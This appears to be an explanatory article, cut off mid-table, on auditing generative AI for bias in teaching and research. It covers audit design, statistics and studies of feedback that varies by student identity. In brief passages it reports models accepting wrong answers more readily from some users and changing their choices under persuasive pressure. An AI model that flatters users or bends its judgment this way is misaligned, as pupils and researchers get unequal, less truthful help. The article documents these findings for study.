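# Auditing Generative AI for Bias in Teaching and Research

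## What is audited and what counts as bias

Generative AI systems are programs that write text or make images on request. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known chatbots of this kind, and many products for schools and libraries run on the same models. Auditing such a system for bias means running a planned test, usually from outside the company that built it, to see whether its outputs differ in ways they should not. It is hard to define which differences should count as bias.

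In education and scholarship, auditors examine student-facing and research-facing uses of generative AI. Student-facing use covers anything whose output reaches or directly affects a student, including tutoring, feedback, and the grades and lesson materials that a teacher produces with a chatbot. For example, a thirteen-year-old pupil writes a letter to her principal about whether community service should be compulsory, and her school's writing tool sends it to a language model and shows her a few comments in the margin. Research-facing use covers scholarly work, including finding, citing, summarising and reviewing papers, and using a model in place of survey respondents. For example, a doctoral student in the first month of a project asks a chatbot for the ten key papers on his topic. Neither student is well placed to notice a problem, because the pupil never sees the comments a classmate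 would have got for the same letter, and the doctoral student does not yet know the field well enough to see who is missing from the list.

Both cases are now common. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, taken in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 95% used AI in at least one way and 94% used it for assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier. For assessed work, 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts and 40% had asked for research ideas. The share who said the risk of biased results put them off was 32%, down from 37%. *Teens in the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 use AI for schoolwork, and that 40% of those users ask for feedback on an answer they have first written themselves.

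Teachers took up AI later. Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (2026) reports that the share of US teachers using AI tools rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, and Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) put it at 62% that spring. Only 15% of the users in the Ipsos poll had graded or written feedback with AI, but 40% had used it to make custom learning plans for students at different skill levels, which is also a form of personalisation. Elsewhere, use varies widely. OECD's *Teaching for today's world* gives an average of about one teacher in three, and about 75% in Singapore.

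Estimates of AI use among researchers differ less than they first appear to. The publisher Wiley found that 84% used AI tools in 2025, according to Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"*, while *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, from the publisher Elsevier, reports 58%. But Wiley's figure for research and publication tasks alone is 62%. The doctoral student's request is less common than general use. In *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), 23% of 3,804 researchers chose AI tools when asked how they typically discover papers, far fewer than chose specialist web search. But more than half of roughly 1,600 researchers told the publisher Frontiers that they had used AI for peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026).

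Most of this use involves general chatbots. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use a multi-purpose tool and 14% use a dedicated tutor. General-purpose models account for 75.9% of the tools that researchers named in a Springer Nature survey with 10,480 responses, summarised in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). An audit of a plain chatbot therefore tests something close to what most people use, though it can miss what a specialised school product adds.

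### How a model produces an answer, and where skew gets in

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A few paragraphs of feedback take several hundred of these steps. Suppose the text so far is "Your opening is", and the model gives "strong" a probability of 0.5, "clear" 0.3 and "vague" 0.2. One run in five will continue with criticism, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the comment will probably be critical too. A pupil who submits the same letter twice could therefore get praise one time and criticism the other.

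A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If *zᵢ* is the model's raw score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. If the probabilities above hold at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature cuts the chance of "vague" from 20% to about 11%. At temperatures near zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, although rounding differences in the hardware and unannounced model updates can still change an answer. If two pupils receive different feedback, that is weak evidence of unfair treatment because the difference may be chance, so auditors repeat each request many times.

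A consistent difference can have several sources. The first is the training text, from which a model learns its probabilities, and which contains far more English than Nepali and far more about some scholars, countries and occupations than others. Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they chose, so it also picks up their taste for, say, a warm tone or an American essay structure. Another source is the system prompt, a block of instructions that a product's developer places ahead of the user's message, usually out of sight. It may contain the pupil's grade level or facts from her school record. Finally, many chatbots now search the web or a database and add the retrieved text to the model's input before it answers. If the doctoral student's chatbot searches an index that holds mostly English-language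 journals, he will get mostly English-language papers however even-handed the model is.

The person asking also supplies a cue. In *Marked Pedagogies*, a study of automated writing feedback, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) list the ways a student's identity can reach a model without being stated in the request: through linked school records, a name, or the style of the writing. They add that most platforms do not disclose how they prompt their models. Schools are not filling the gap, since only 18% of US public-school teachers report any formal guidance from administrators on using AI tools, according to Malek Ash and Senseman (2026) in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. An outside auditor therefore often sees only the input and output, and can establish that a difference exists but not which stage produced it.

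### Five kinds of bias

Researchers disagree on what "bias" means. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found two broad conceptions. In the technical conception, bias is a property of an algorithm's performance, and for some authors merely a statistical parameter to tune. The sociotechnical conception concerns what a system does to people, and is the useful one for audits in education. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, give a workable definition of it: systematic error or variation in a system's outputs that produces distorted or harmful outcomes for particular individuals or groups. This definition excludes chance variation and faults that affect everyone alike.

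Five kinds of bias come up in teaching and research. *Representational bias* is stereotyping, demeaning or leaving out a group in generated text or images, as when a set of generated physics problems contains no female engineer. *Cultural bias* treats one culture's values, examples or style as the default. For example, a pupil who learned to lead up to her thesis slowly may get feedback that a good essay states it in the first paragraph. *Linguistic bias* is giving people worse answers or judging them more harshly because of their language, dialect or accent.

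*Disciplinary bias* is a systematic difference in accuracy, coverage or judgement between academic fields, topics or methods. A chatbot might list sound papers in machine learning and poor ones in medieval history, or rate an interview study below an experiment of equal quality. The fifth kind, *misinformation-related bias*, is a higher rate of false claims for some topics, languages or users than for others. A chatbot that answered a question about vaccines correctly in English and wrongly in Hausa would show both this and linguistic bias. The categories overlap, and it matters little whether each case is filed under exactly one.

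An audit needs to distinguish bias from inaccuracy. If a chatbot invents one reference in ten in every field, a doctoral student should not rely on it, but it is not biased. If it invents one in twenty in biology and one in four in history, it is also biased, because it serves historians worse than biologists. A list of ten real, relevant papers can be biased too, if all ten come from American universities and good work from elsewhere exists. But to call that list skewed, an auditor needs a baseline distribution to compare it with, and the published literature is itself lopsided.

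Unequal service and demeaning portrayal can also occur separately. A pupil gets unequal service when her feedback is less useful than another's for the same work, even if it is friendly. Tan and colleagues found more praise and less substantive criticism for several groups of students. Praise is pleasant to read but gives a writer little to revise. Demeaning portrayal concerns what the text conveys about people. If every immigrant parent in a generated reading passage cleans houses, the passage is at fault even if every pupil in the class receives it and learns to read from it equally well. An auditor has to compare what different users get to find unequal service, but that comparison would miss a stereotype in a passage that every user shares.

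### When is a difference a fault?

Many people would agree that an applicant's ethnicity should not affect a loan decision. Teaching is less simple, because good teachers adapt to each student and companies sell AI tutors on the promise that they will do the same. Tan and colleagues, who document considerable stereotyping, still hold that varying feedback by student is "not inherently undesirable" and may be better than ignoring who the student is, provided that the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. So an auditor who finds differences has to say which ones are acceptable.

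One standard is identical treatment, which means the same work should get the same response, apart from random variation, whoever submits it. Any consistent difference linked to a student's identity then counts as bias. This standard is practical because the auditor doesn't need a theory of what each student requires. However, a tool can pass the audit by ignoring a dyslexic pupil's request for shorter sentences.

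Fairness research has relied heavily on this answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 bias benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and found that 32 are based on it. They argue that it confuses unjust discrimination with the recognition of differences that matter. One of their questions concerns a shop that forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. Under US law, the shop may refuse a baseball cap but would have to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. Half of their 16,000 questions call for different answers for different groups and half call for the same answer, so a model cannot do well by always or never differentiating. None of the questions is about teaching, so their argument applies to the classroom only by analogy, but the analogy with a pupil's learning needs is close.

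A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), proposes that models may do badly on such questions because of "fairness heuristic substitution" rather than a lack of ability. The name borrows from the psychology of people who answer an easy question in place of a hard one. If this explanation is right, poor scores would be weak evidence that a model cannot recognise a relevant difference.

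A second answer is that the tool may adapt only to the ability a pupil has shown. It may respond to the errors in her letter and to her earlier work, but not to a label attached to her. Bias is then any difference in how the tool treats pupils whose work is the same. Most teachers would probably like this rule, but shown ability is not a fully neutral measure. Past marks reflect the judgements of past teachers, and a tool that treats dialect features as mistakes will underrate pupils who use them.

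Under the third answer, the tool may also adapt to a stated need. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teenagers with a formal US plan for disability or special-needs support had set up or adjusted an AI tool to suit their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one. It would be odd to call the resulting adaptation bias. Under this standard, a tool is biased if it guesses a need from a name or an ethnicity, or if it ignores a stated need or responds to it with lower expectations.

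Equal outcomes is the most demanding of the four. It requires that students from different groups end up learning equally well, so treatment may have to differ, and identical feedback counts as biased if it leaves one group behind. As in other debates about equality, one objection is that outcomes depend on much besides the tool, and another is that a tool could close a gap by helping the strongest students less. Auditors would also have to follow real students over time, because comparing outputs cannot show whether the groups learned equally well.

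The four answers lead to different judgments when the pupil's letter arrives with a record that marks her as an English language learner. Suppose she gets comments on spelling and verb tense, while a classmate who submitted the same letter without the label gets comments on his argument, a pattern close to what Tan and colleagues found. This is biased by the standard of identical treatment, and also by that of shown ability, because the two letters show the same ability. Under stated need, extra help with English would be fine, but omitting advice on her argument would not. Under equal outcomes, the judgment would depend on both pupils' later writing. If the only difference were a surname instead of the label, the difference in comments would be biased under the first three answers, and there would be no obvious way to defend it under equal outcomes. Findings about names are therefore less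 open to dispute than findings about labels that might mark a real need.

Some audits avoid part of the dispute by counting only differences in quality as bias. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) define pedagogical fairness as tutoring quality that does not vary systematically with student demographics. They score, for example, whether the tutor locates the student's mistake and gives her a next step she can act on. They also count words and questions per turn, but treat those measures as neither good nor bad in themselves. This division seems right, because a newcomer to English may well want shorter explanations, but no theory of personalisation implies that a tutor should be worse at finding her mistakes.

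For the doctoral student, personalisation matters less. If he says that he studies schools in Nepal, he should get papers that fit that stated need, but a chatbot that infers his interests from a Nepali surname is guessing. It is harder to set the baseline for a fair list, and people in different places may set it differently. Shrestha and colleagues point out that criteria of fairness often don't apply across cultures. Direct eye contact suggests confidence in many Western settings and disrespect in Japan, so a system that rewards it would be fair in one place and not in the other. Yet the people who write the criteria are concentrated in a few countries. In the 692 publications on AI bias that Shrestha and colleagues analysed, the United States accounts for 48.7% of first-authored papers, and for 58.3% in the subfield that supplies general definitions and methods to the rest.

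## How an audit is designed and how design choices change the result

Once auditors have settled on a standard of fairness, most test for it with a method borrowed from field experiments on hiring. In the best-known of these, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés and gave each one a name that Americans tend to associate with either white or Black people. Résumés with white-associated names drew about 50% more calls from employers. They had assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

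The same experiment costs less and is better controlled with a language model. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé under two names, so researchers have to compare averages across different résumés. A model that keeps no memory between requests can judge the same résumé under both names. An audit that repeats a request, changing only one detail, is called a *paired-prompt test*. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises one in which Prasanna Tambe and colleagues changed only the names and pronouns in job candidates' résumés and interview transcripts and had 11 models rate them. Women and members of racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men, often by just a few percentage points. The adverse impact ratio, a common hiring statistic that divides one group's selection rate by another's, was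 too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a claim about harm that is specific enough for the results to contradict. For example, an auditor can test the claim that when a teacher asks a chatbot to choose between two equally good pupils, the choice depends on their race. "Chatbots are racist" is too vague to test. Baldwin (2025), in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, tested the claim about pupils on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

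The auditor next chooses a task in which the harm could occur. Baldwin wrote requests as a teacher who has to give a maths award to one of two pupils based on a test. Each request contained 20 multiple-choice questions from a US national fourth-grade assessment, along with both pupils' answers and scores. The two scores were always equal, but unless they were perfect, the pupils had got different questions right, which could serve as a pretext for choosing one pupil over the other.

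The auditor then needs an identity cue, a detail that signals which group a person belongs to. When Baldwin stated each pupil's race in early trials, GPT-3.5 chose a winner less often and more often remarked that race was irrelevant. Baldwin therefore switched to first names, such as Susan and Latoya, for which at least 90% of the people with that name in US mortgage records are of one race. A stated label leaves no doubt about the group, but it can reveal what the test is about. Auditors of essay feedback also have to choose between stating the group and implying it.

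Everything except the identity being tested has to stay the same or balance out. Baldwin generated 125 pairs of answer sheets at each of four score levels and used each pair four times, swapping which pupil had which sheet and whose name came first. That made 2,000 requests per model. The order matters because position can affect a model's choice as much as identity. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a university place. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases and the person listed first in 57.2%. If Baldwin had always listed the white pupil first, a preference for the first position could have looked like a racial preference.

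Outputs vary by chance, so the auditor also has to repeat the request. The auditor can run one prompt many times or, as in Baldwin's audit, run many variants once each.

The auditor then has to turn the outputs into data. Baldwin sorted them into Black pupil, white pupil and no choice, set the last group aside and compared the rest with an even split. GPT-3.5 chose the Black pupil 1,061 times out of 1,596, or 66.5%. GPT-4 did so 291 times out of 567, or 51.3%, which is well within the range expected by chance. But GPT-4 declined to choose in 71.7% of cases, including all 500 with perfect scores. The choices it did make are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 55%, which rules out a preference as strong as GPT-3.5's but not a mild one.

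Finally, the auditor tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain, allowing for the number of comparisons, and separately measures how large it is. Rozado's models also chose people for unwelcome outcomes such as a layoff, and picked the man in 51.3% of about 24,000 cases. The same percentage was well within chance in Baldwin's 567 choices. In Rozado's much larger sample, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if gender made no difference) was about 0.0001. Yet Cohen's *h*, a standardised gap between two proportions, was only 0.05, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

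### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor has a chatbot grade each of 200 essays on a scale from 1 to 6, five times under the name Emily and five times under the name Lakisha, for 2,000 grades in all. For each essay, the auditor subtracts Lakisha's average grade from Emily's. Suppose the 200 differences have a mean of 0.12 points and a standard deviation of 0.8.

The standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary between samples of essays, is 0.8/√200, or about 0.057. Dividing the mean by it gives *t* = 0.12/0.057, or about 2.1, and a p-value of about 0.035, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.23 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to nearly a quarter of a point. The standardised difference is 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. A gap of 0.12 points is about what would result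 if one essay in eight lost a whole point under the name Lakisha and the others kept their marks.

Although runs on the same essay differ somewhat, an essay that happens to do badly under one name will tend to do so on every run. Counting the 2,000 outputs as 1,000 independent pairs ignores this and makes the result look much stronger. If the temperature were so low that all five runs always returned the same mark, the 1,000 pairs would be 200 pairs, each repeated five times. The formula would still give a standard error of 0.8/√1000, or 0.025, and a *t* of 4.7, even though the repeats add no information.

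Let *b* be the standard deviation, across essays, of the name's true effect, and let *w* be the standard deviation between runs on one essay under one name. With *n* essays and *r* runs per name, the standard error is √((*b*² + 2*w*²/*r*)/*n*). Extra runs shrink only the 2*w*²/*r* term. If *w* is 0.5, the standard deviation of 0.8 with five runs per name implies that *b*² is 0.54. Increasing the runs per name to fifty would require 20,000 outputs and lower the standard error only from 0.057 to 0.052. Doubling the number of essays instead would lower it to 0.040 with 4,000 outputs.

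Now suppose the auditor had compared ten pairs of names on both marks and length of feedback, and this was the smallest of the 20 p-values. If names made no difference anywhere and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.035 or less would be 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Since 0.035 is above this limit, the result would not be statistically significant after the correction.

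A false discovery rate correction is less strict. It aims to limit the share of false alarms among the differences an auditor reports, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The most common version is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005 and so on up to 0.05. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. The invented result could be accepted only if at least 14 of the 20 p-values were 0.05 or lower.

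The audit was also too small. If the true standardised difference is 0.15, a single test on 200 essays has only about a 56% chance of detecting it. Reaching the customary 80% chance, or 80% power, would take roughly (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.15², or about 350 essays, where 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the corrected limit of 0.0025, the number rises to about 665. A small audit also tends to exaggerate the differences it detects. With 200 essays, only a mean difference of at least 0.11 points can reach significance, so if the true gap were 0.06, every significant result would be nearly twice the true size or more.

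An audit should also state which standard deviation it used to calculate the effect size. The 0.15 is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the *differences*, but many studies divide by the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If the essays' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the second method gives 0.10 for the same gap. Effect sizes from two audits are comparable only if both use the same method.

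### A different task can give a different result

Good statistics cannot make up for using the wrong task in an audit. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on three kinds of task. In one, the models answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions after an instruction such as "You are a female" or "You are a migrant". Only five of 720 comparisons between such personas were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction.

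The results showed a clearer pattern when the model graded answers. The user now stated a sex, answered one of the same questions and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted more answers from female users than from male users, even when the answers were wrong. This leniency can disadvantage female pupils, because pupils learn less when a chatbot approves their mistakes instead of correcting them.

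The gaps were widest in salary advice. The researchers asked each model what starting salary a specialist in Denver should request, 30 times for each combination of persona, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were statistically significant, far more than the 5% expected by chance, and in many cases the suggested salaries were substantially lower for women. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher salary suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases.

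An auditor who had used only the test questions would have passed all four models. This is plausible, because identity has much less room to affect the answer to a question with one right answer than to affect a salary suggestion. However, the persona described the model in the test questions and the user in the other tasks, so the type of task may not fully explain the different results. The 30 salary runs also all used the same wording. They show that this request produces different numbers for different people, but another wording might produce a different gap.

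Artificial tests might still be useful if they ranked models correctly. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked this for stereotypes about gender and occupation by comparing artificial tests with realistic tasks. They call the artificial ones "trick tests" because they are contrived to bring out a stereotype. In one, the model is told that a physician hired a secretary because "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and must identify who "she" is. Another measures whether a male or a female word is more likely to follow a fragment such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a description of an imaginary software user with that job, and a short passage about such a person for learners of English.

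Lum and colleagues scored the texts in three ways across 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female. For each occupation, let *m* be the share of texts about a man and *f* the share about a woman. The neutrality score averages the absolute gap |*m* − *f*|. The skew score averages *m* − *f*, so opposite gaps cancel out. The stereotype score averages the share of texts that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it. A model that always followed the stereotype, making every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman, would get the worst possible score of 1 for neutrality and stereotype but the best possible score of 0 for skew.

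Among three sizes of Llama 2, a model family from Meta, the middle one looked least biased on all three artificial "trick tests". In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine combinations of task and score, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped language exercises. The study covered seven models, all of them now old, and one type of stereotype, so it does not prove that every artificial test is useless. Still, a school that wants to know whether its AI-generated reading passages are biased should test those passages directly.

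Whether an audit asks for ratings or choices can also change its result. Rozado describes an earlier résumé study in which models favoured women when they chose between two candidates, but rated men and women about equally when they saw one résumé at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally et al., 2026) reports a similar effect for tweets with the same meaning in standard and African American English. One likely reason is that a coarse scale can hide a slight preference by giving both candidates a four out of five, while a forced choice reveals it. The audit's format needs to match how the model is used, such as single ratings for a teacher who has essays graded one at a time, or choices for one who asks for a prizewinner.

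An audit that records only a model's first choice can miss bias in how easily the model changes that choice. *FairStress*, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in October 2026, presents 300 decisions between two candidates in fields that include education. After the model makes an ordinary comparison, the benchmark adds a persuasive remark, for example that a senior leader prefers candidate B, and checks whether the model changes its choice. A matching remark supports the other candidate. How easily the same argument changed a model's choice depended on which group it favoured, and the difference grew as the prompts stated identity more explicitly. There was little difference when the prompts contained no demographic information. In teaching, an audit of first marks would pass a chatbot that gave two pupils the same mark but raised it more readily for one of them when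 they objected.

### Answers and the text that precedes them

Some researchers look beyond a model's answers. In *When AI Hesitates*, an interview about his research, Lai (2026) argues that auditing final outputs does not let researchers understand what a model is doing. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), the study itself, examines models that write intermediate text before they reply, and has been published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its method adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or faces as fast as they can. In one round, for example, men and careers share one key while women and family share another. The pairings then switch, and most people slow down. Psychologists take the delay as a sign of a stereotyped association, even in people who would reject the stereotype if asked.

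A model has no reaction time to measure, so Lee and Lai counted the tokens it used. They told each model to sort men under career and women under family, or the reverse, and then asked where a name such as "Steve" belonged. Both versions of the rule are equally easy to follow, so the answers themselves provide little evidence about bias. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more tokens when the rule contradicted the usual association. The effect size, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference in tokens divided by their standard deviation), ranged from 0.53 to 1.26 in nine of ten tests for o3-mini and from 0.12 to 0.72 in eight tests for DeepSeek-R1.

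Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did the opposite, writing more when the rule matched the stereotypes about race and gender. It also used the abbreviation for the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in about 16% of its reasoning texts, which suggests that it had recognised the experiment. Recognition alone does not explain the reversal, because the abbreviation appeared more often when the rule went against the association. An auditor who adapts a famous test still has to account for models having been trained on text about it.

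Lee and Lai's results also depended on how they treated refusals. o3-mini refused to sort a word in 6% of requests, and 85% of those requests used a counter-stereotypical rule. Claude refused 21% of requests, and 84% of those used a stereotypical rule. Because refusals tend to be long, Lee and Lai left them out of the main analysis. Including them raised o3-mini's effect sizes in the three race tests from 0.64–0.72 to 0.78–0.82.

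The gap in token counts is real, but whether it amounts to bias is debatable. All five models in the study also wrote more when they had to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant, so the measure picks up a clash with any familiar association. A few dozen extra tokens also harm nobody by themselves. Calling the gap hesitation is an interpretation, and Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, object to treating such text as a record of thinking at all. Lee and Lai warn against taking the human analogy too far, and point out that people sort under time pressure while the models did not.

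The measure would matter more to schools if it predicted unfair decisions. There is some evidence that a related test does. In that test, a model matches a list of words to two groups. The score is the sum of the shares of words matched stereotypically in two categories, minus 1, so zero means no bias. If a model matches 80% of the home words to Julia and 90% of the work words to Ben, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical scenarios. No comparable evidence links token counts to grading.

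Results also conflict on whether reasoning reduces bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction across ten models, whereas *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reduction in some settings. An auditor should therefore record whether reasoning was on and test the setting that pupils will use.

### Threats to validity and the usual remedies

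Even a balanced, well-powered comparison can measure the wrong thing. Names, for example, can suggest more than race or gender. Lakisha may suggest a poorer family as well as a Black one. The white-associated names in Baldwin's audit were Mary, Susan, Jennifer, Patricia and Linda, which are old-fashioned for today's fourth-graders. When Baldwin asked GPT-4 about the names, it linked Susan and Linda to the mid-twentieth century. Baldwin also notes that some names appear more often in training text, which could affect a model's choices for reasons unrelated to race.

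The usual remedy is to use many names per group and match them on class, age and frequency as far as possible. Rozado used the 200 most common names for each ethnic group. It also helps to state the parents' occupations in the prompt, so that the name is not the only clue to class, or to repeat the audit with a cue other than a name. Names need the same statistical care as essays, because ten thousand requests that use one Emily and one Lakisha still test only two names.

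Wording is another source of false findings, since a small change in a prompt can change the answer. Auditors can address this by testing many paraphrases and including them in the analysis. Lee and Lai used 20 versions of each request and a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the effect of interest together with a separate offset for each wording. The offsets account for some phrasings drawing longer replies than others. If the bias itself may be larger under some phrasings, the model also needs a separate effect for each wording. A simpler check is to change the setting and see whether the result holds. Tambe and colleagues altered their prompts, described a mostly white district instead of a diverse one, and removed the interview transcripts, and the small differences in ratings remained. This is better evidence of a stable pattern than a very low p-value from one prompt.

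Model versions change, sometimes without notice. Baldwin sent identical requests to two models and found a two-to-one preference in GPT-3.5 but no detectable preference in GPT-4. Auditors therefore record the exact version and date, use a dated copy of the model where the company offers one, keep the prompts and outputs, and repeat the audit after an update. Results from models that anyone can download are easier to check because a later researcher can run the same copy. Newer systems have long since replaced GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and o3-mini, so the figures for those models are better evidence about audit methods than about the chatbots pupils use now.

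Most auditors use software to send prompts directly to a model through its programming interface (API), while pupils use a finished product with hidden instructions and often a memory of past chats. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the two. In the study, 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 users of Google's Gemini pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the replies, and the researchers sent the same prompts to the same models through the API. When asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, including one about which subjects to study at college, answers varied more in users' accounts than through the API.

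Ten simulated users, each with a borrowed chat history or an invented profile, took a 514-question knowledge test. For GPT-4o mini with chat histories, 23% of the questions drew at least one reply that had not appeared in any of ten plain API runs, which used no history or profile. The range of scores was comparable to the 3.7-percentage-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. An auditor who relies on plain API calls can therefore miss answers that real pupils get.

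The study shows that answers vary between users, but it doesn't establish bias, because its main results don't measure which groups got worse answers. A finished product also differs from the API in more than memory, so personalisation may not explain the whole gap between them. Half of the people who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recommend adding simulated users to standard tests and checking the simulated users against real ones. The check is necessary because their invented profiles sometimes produced more varied answers than real accounts did. They also ask companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic user profiles. The most direct remedy is to test the finished product through ordinary accounts, although a company may still dispute the result, as one did over a test of school products.

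When there are too many outputs to read, auditors often have another language model score them, a method called *LLM-as-a-judge*. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images, uses this method for 31 open-ended questions. A judge model identifies the opinions in each answer and flags those that show bias about gender, race or similar traits. The bias rate is the share of answers with at least one flagged opinion. This is fast and cheap, but the judge can also be biased. Suppose that 10% of the comments to Emily and 10% of those to Lakisha are condescending, and that the judge catches 90% of the condescending comments to Emily but only 60% of those to Lakisha. The audit will report rates of 9% and 6%, a difference that comes entirely from the judge.

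AI judges are also poor at estimating what a particular person would value. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared four of them with real users of a personalised tool that writes research reports. The test included two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always guessing "liked" would be right two times in three. None of the four judges did significantly better. A likely reason, described in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, is that a judge can argue fluently for either conclusion when several lines of reasoning are defensible. A well-written justification is therefore no evidence that the score is right.

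The recommendation study's remedy was to train the judge on records of what users actually did. For feedback on essays, the nearest equivalent is to have teachers score a sample and to report how often the judge agrees with them for each group of pupils, because an overall agreement rate could hide the kind of error in the Emily and Lakisha example. The auditor should also remove names from the text before the judge sees it, and use judges from more than one developer. When a simple count is enough, such as the number of comments about the argument rather than the spelling, it is safer than a judge's opinion of quality.

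## Experiments that change only the student's identity

For *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan and colleagues took 300 letters from eighth-graders to their principals about community service, a real American school assignment, and 300 essays arguing that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. They asked four models to comment on each one as a middle-school English teacher, changing only the description of the writer. The models were Meta's small Llama-3.1 8B and larger Llama-3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

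### Feedback on the same essay

The baseline prompt gave no information about the writer. A "marked" prompt added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American." Most descriptions also had a "comparative" prompt, which named the more favoured counterpart, such as white, male or motivated. English language learners and students with a learning disability had no such counterpart, so Tan and colleagues compared the feedback for these students with the baseline.

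They then looked for words that appeared more often in one version of the feedback than in the other. As an invented example, suppose "evidence" appears 100 times in 50,000 words of feedback to students labelled Black, and 200 times in 50,000 words of feedback on the same essays to students labelled white. The odds of the word are 100 to 49,900 in the first set and 200 to 49,800 in the second. The ratio of these odds is about 0.5, and its natural logarithm, the *log-odds ratio*, is about −0.7. The minus sign means that the word appeared less often in feedback to students labelled Black.

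Dividing the log-odds ratio by its standard error, here roughly √(1/100 + 1/200) or 0.12, gives a *z*-score of −5.7, well past the usual threshold of ±1.96. If the counts were 2 and 4, the log-odds ratio would be the same but the *z*-score would be only −0.8. The full method also adds an amount to both counts, based on how common the word is in the two sets together, so that rare words don't produce extreme ratios.

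Tan and colleagues did this for each model separately. They dropped topic words such as "alien" and kept words that passed the threshold in more than one model. The table shows some of the top 20 words for six of the descriptions.

| Description added | Compared with | More common in the feedback | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | No description | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
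| Learning disability | No description | great, easier, shorter, let's | vague, analysis, reasoning |
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, claim, data, detail |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | great, love, let's, interesting | nuanced, structure, academic, clarity |

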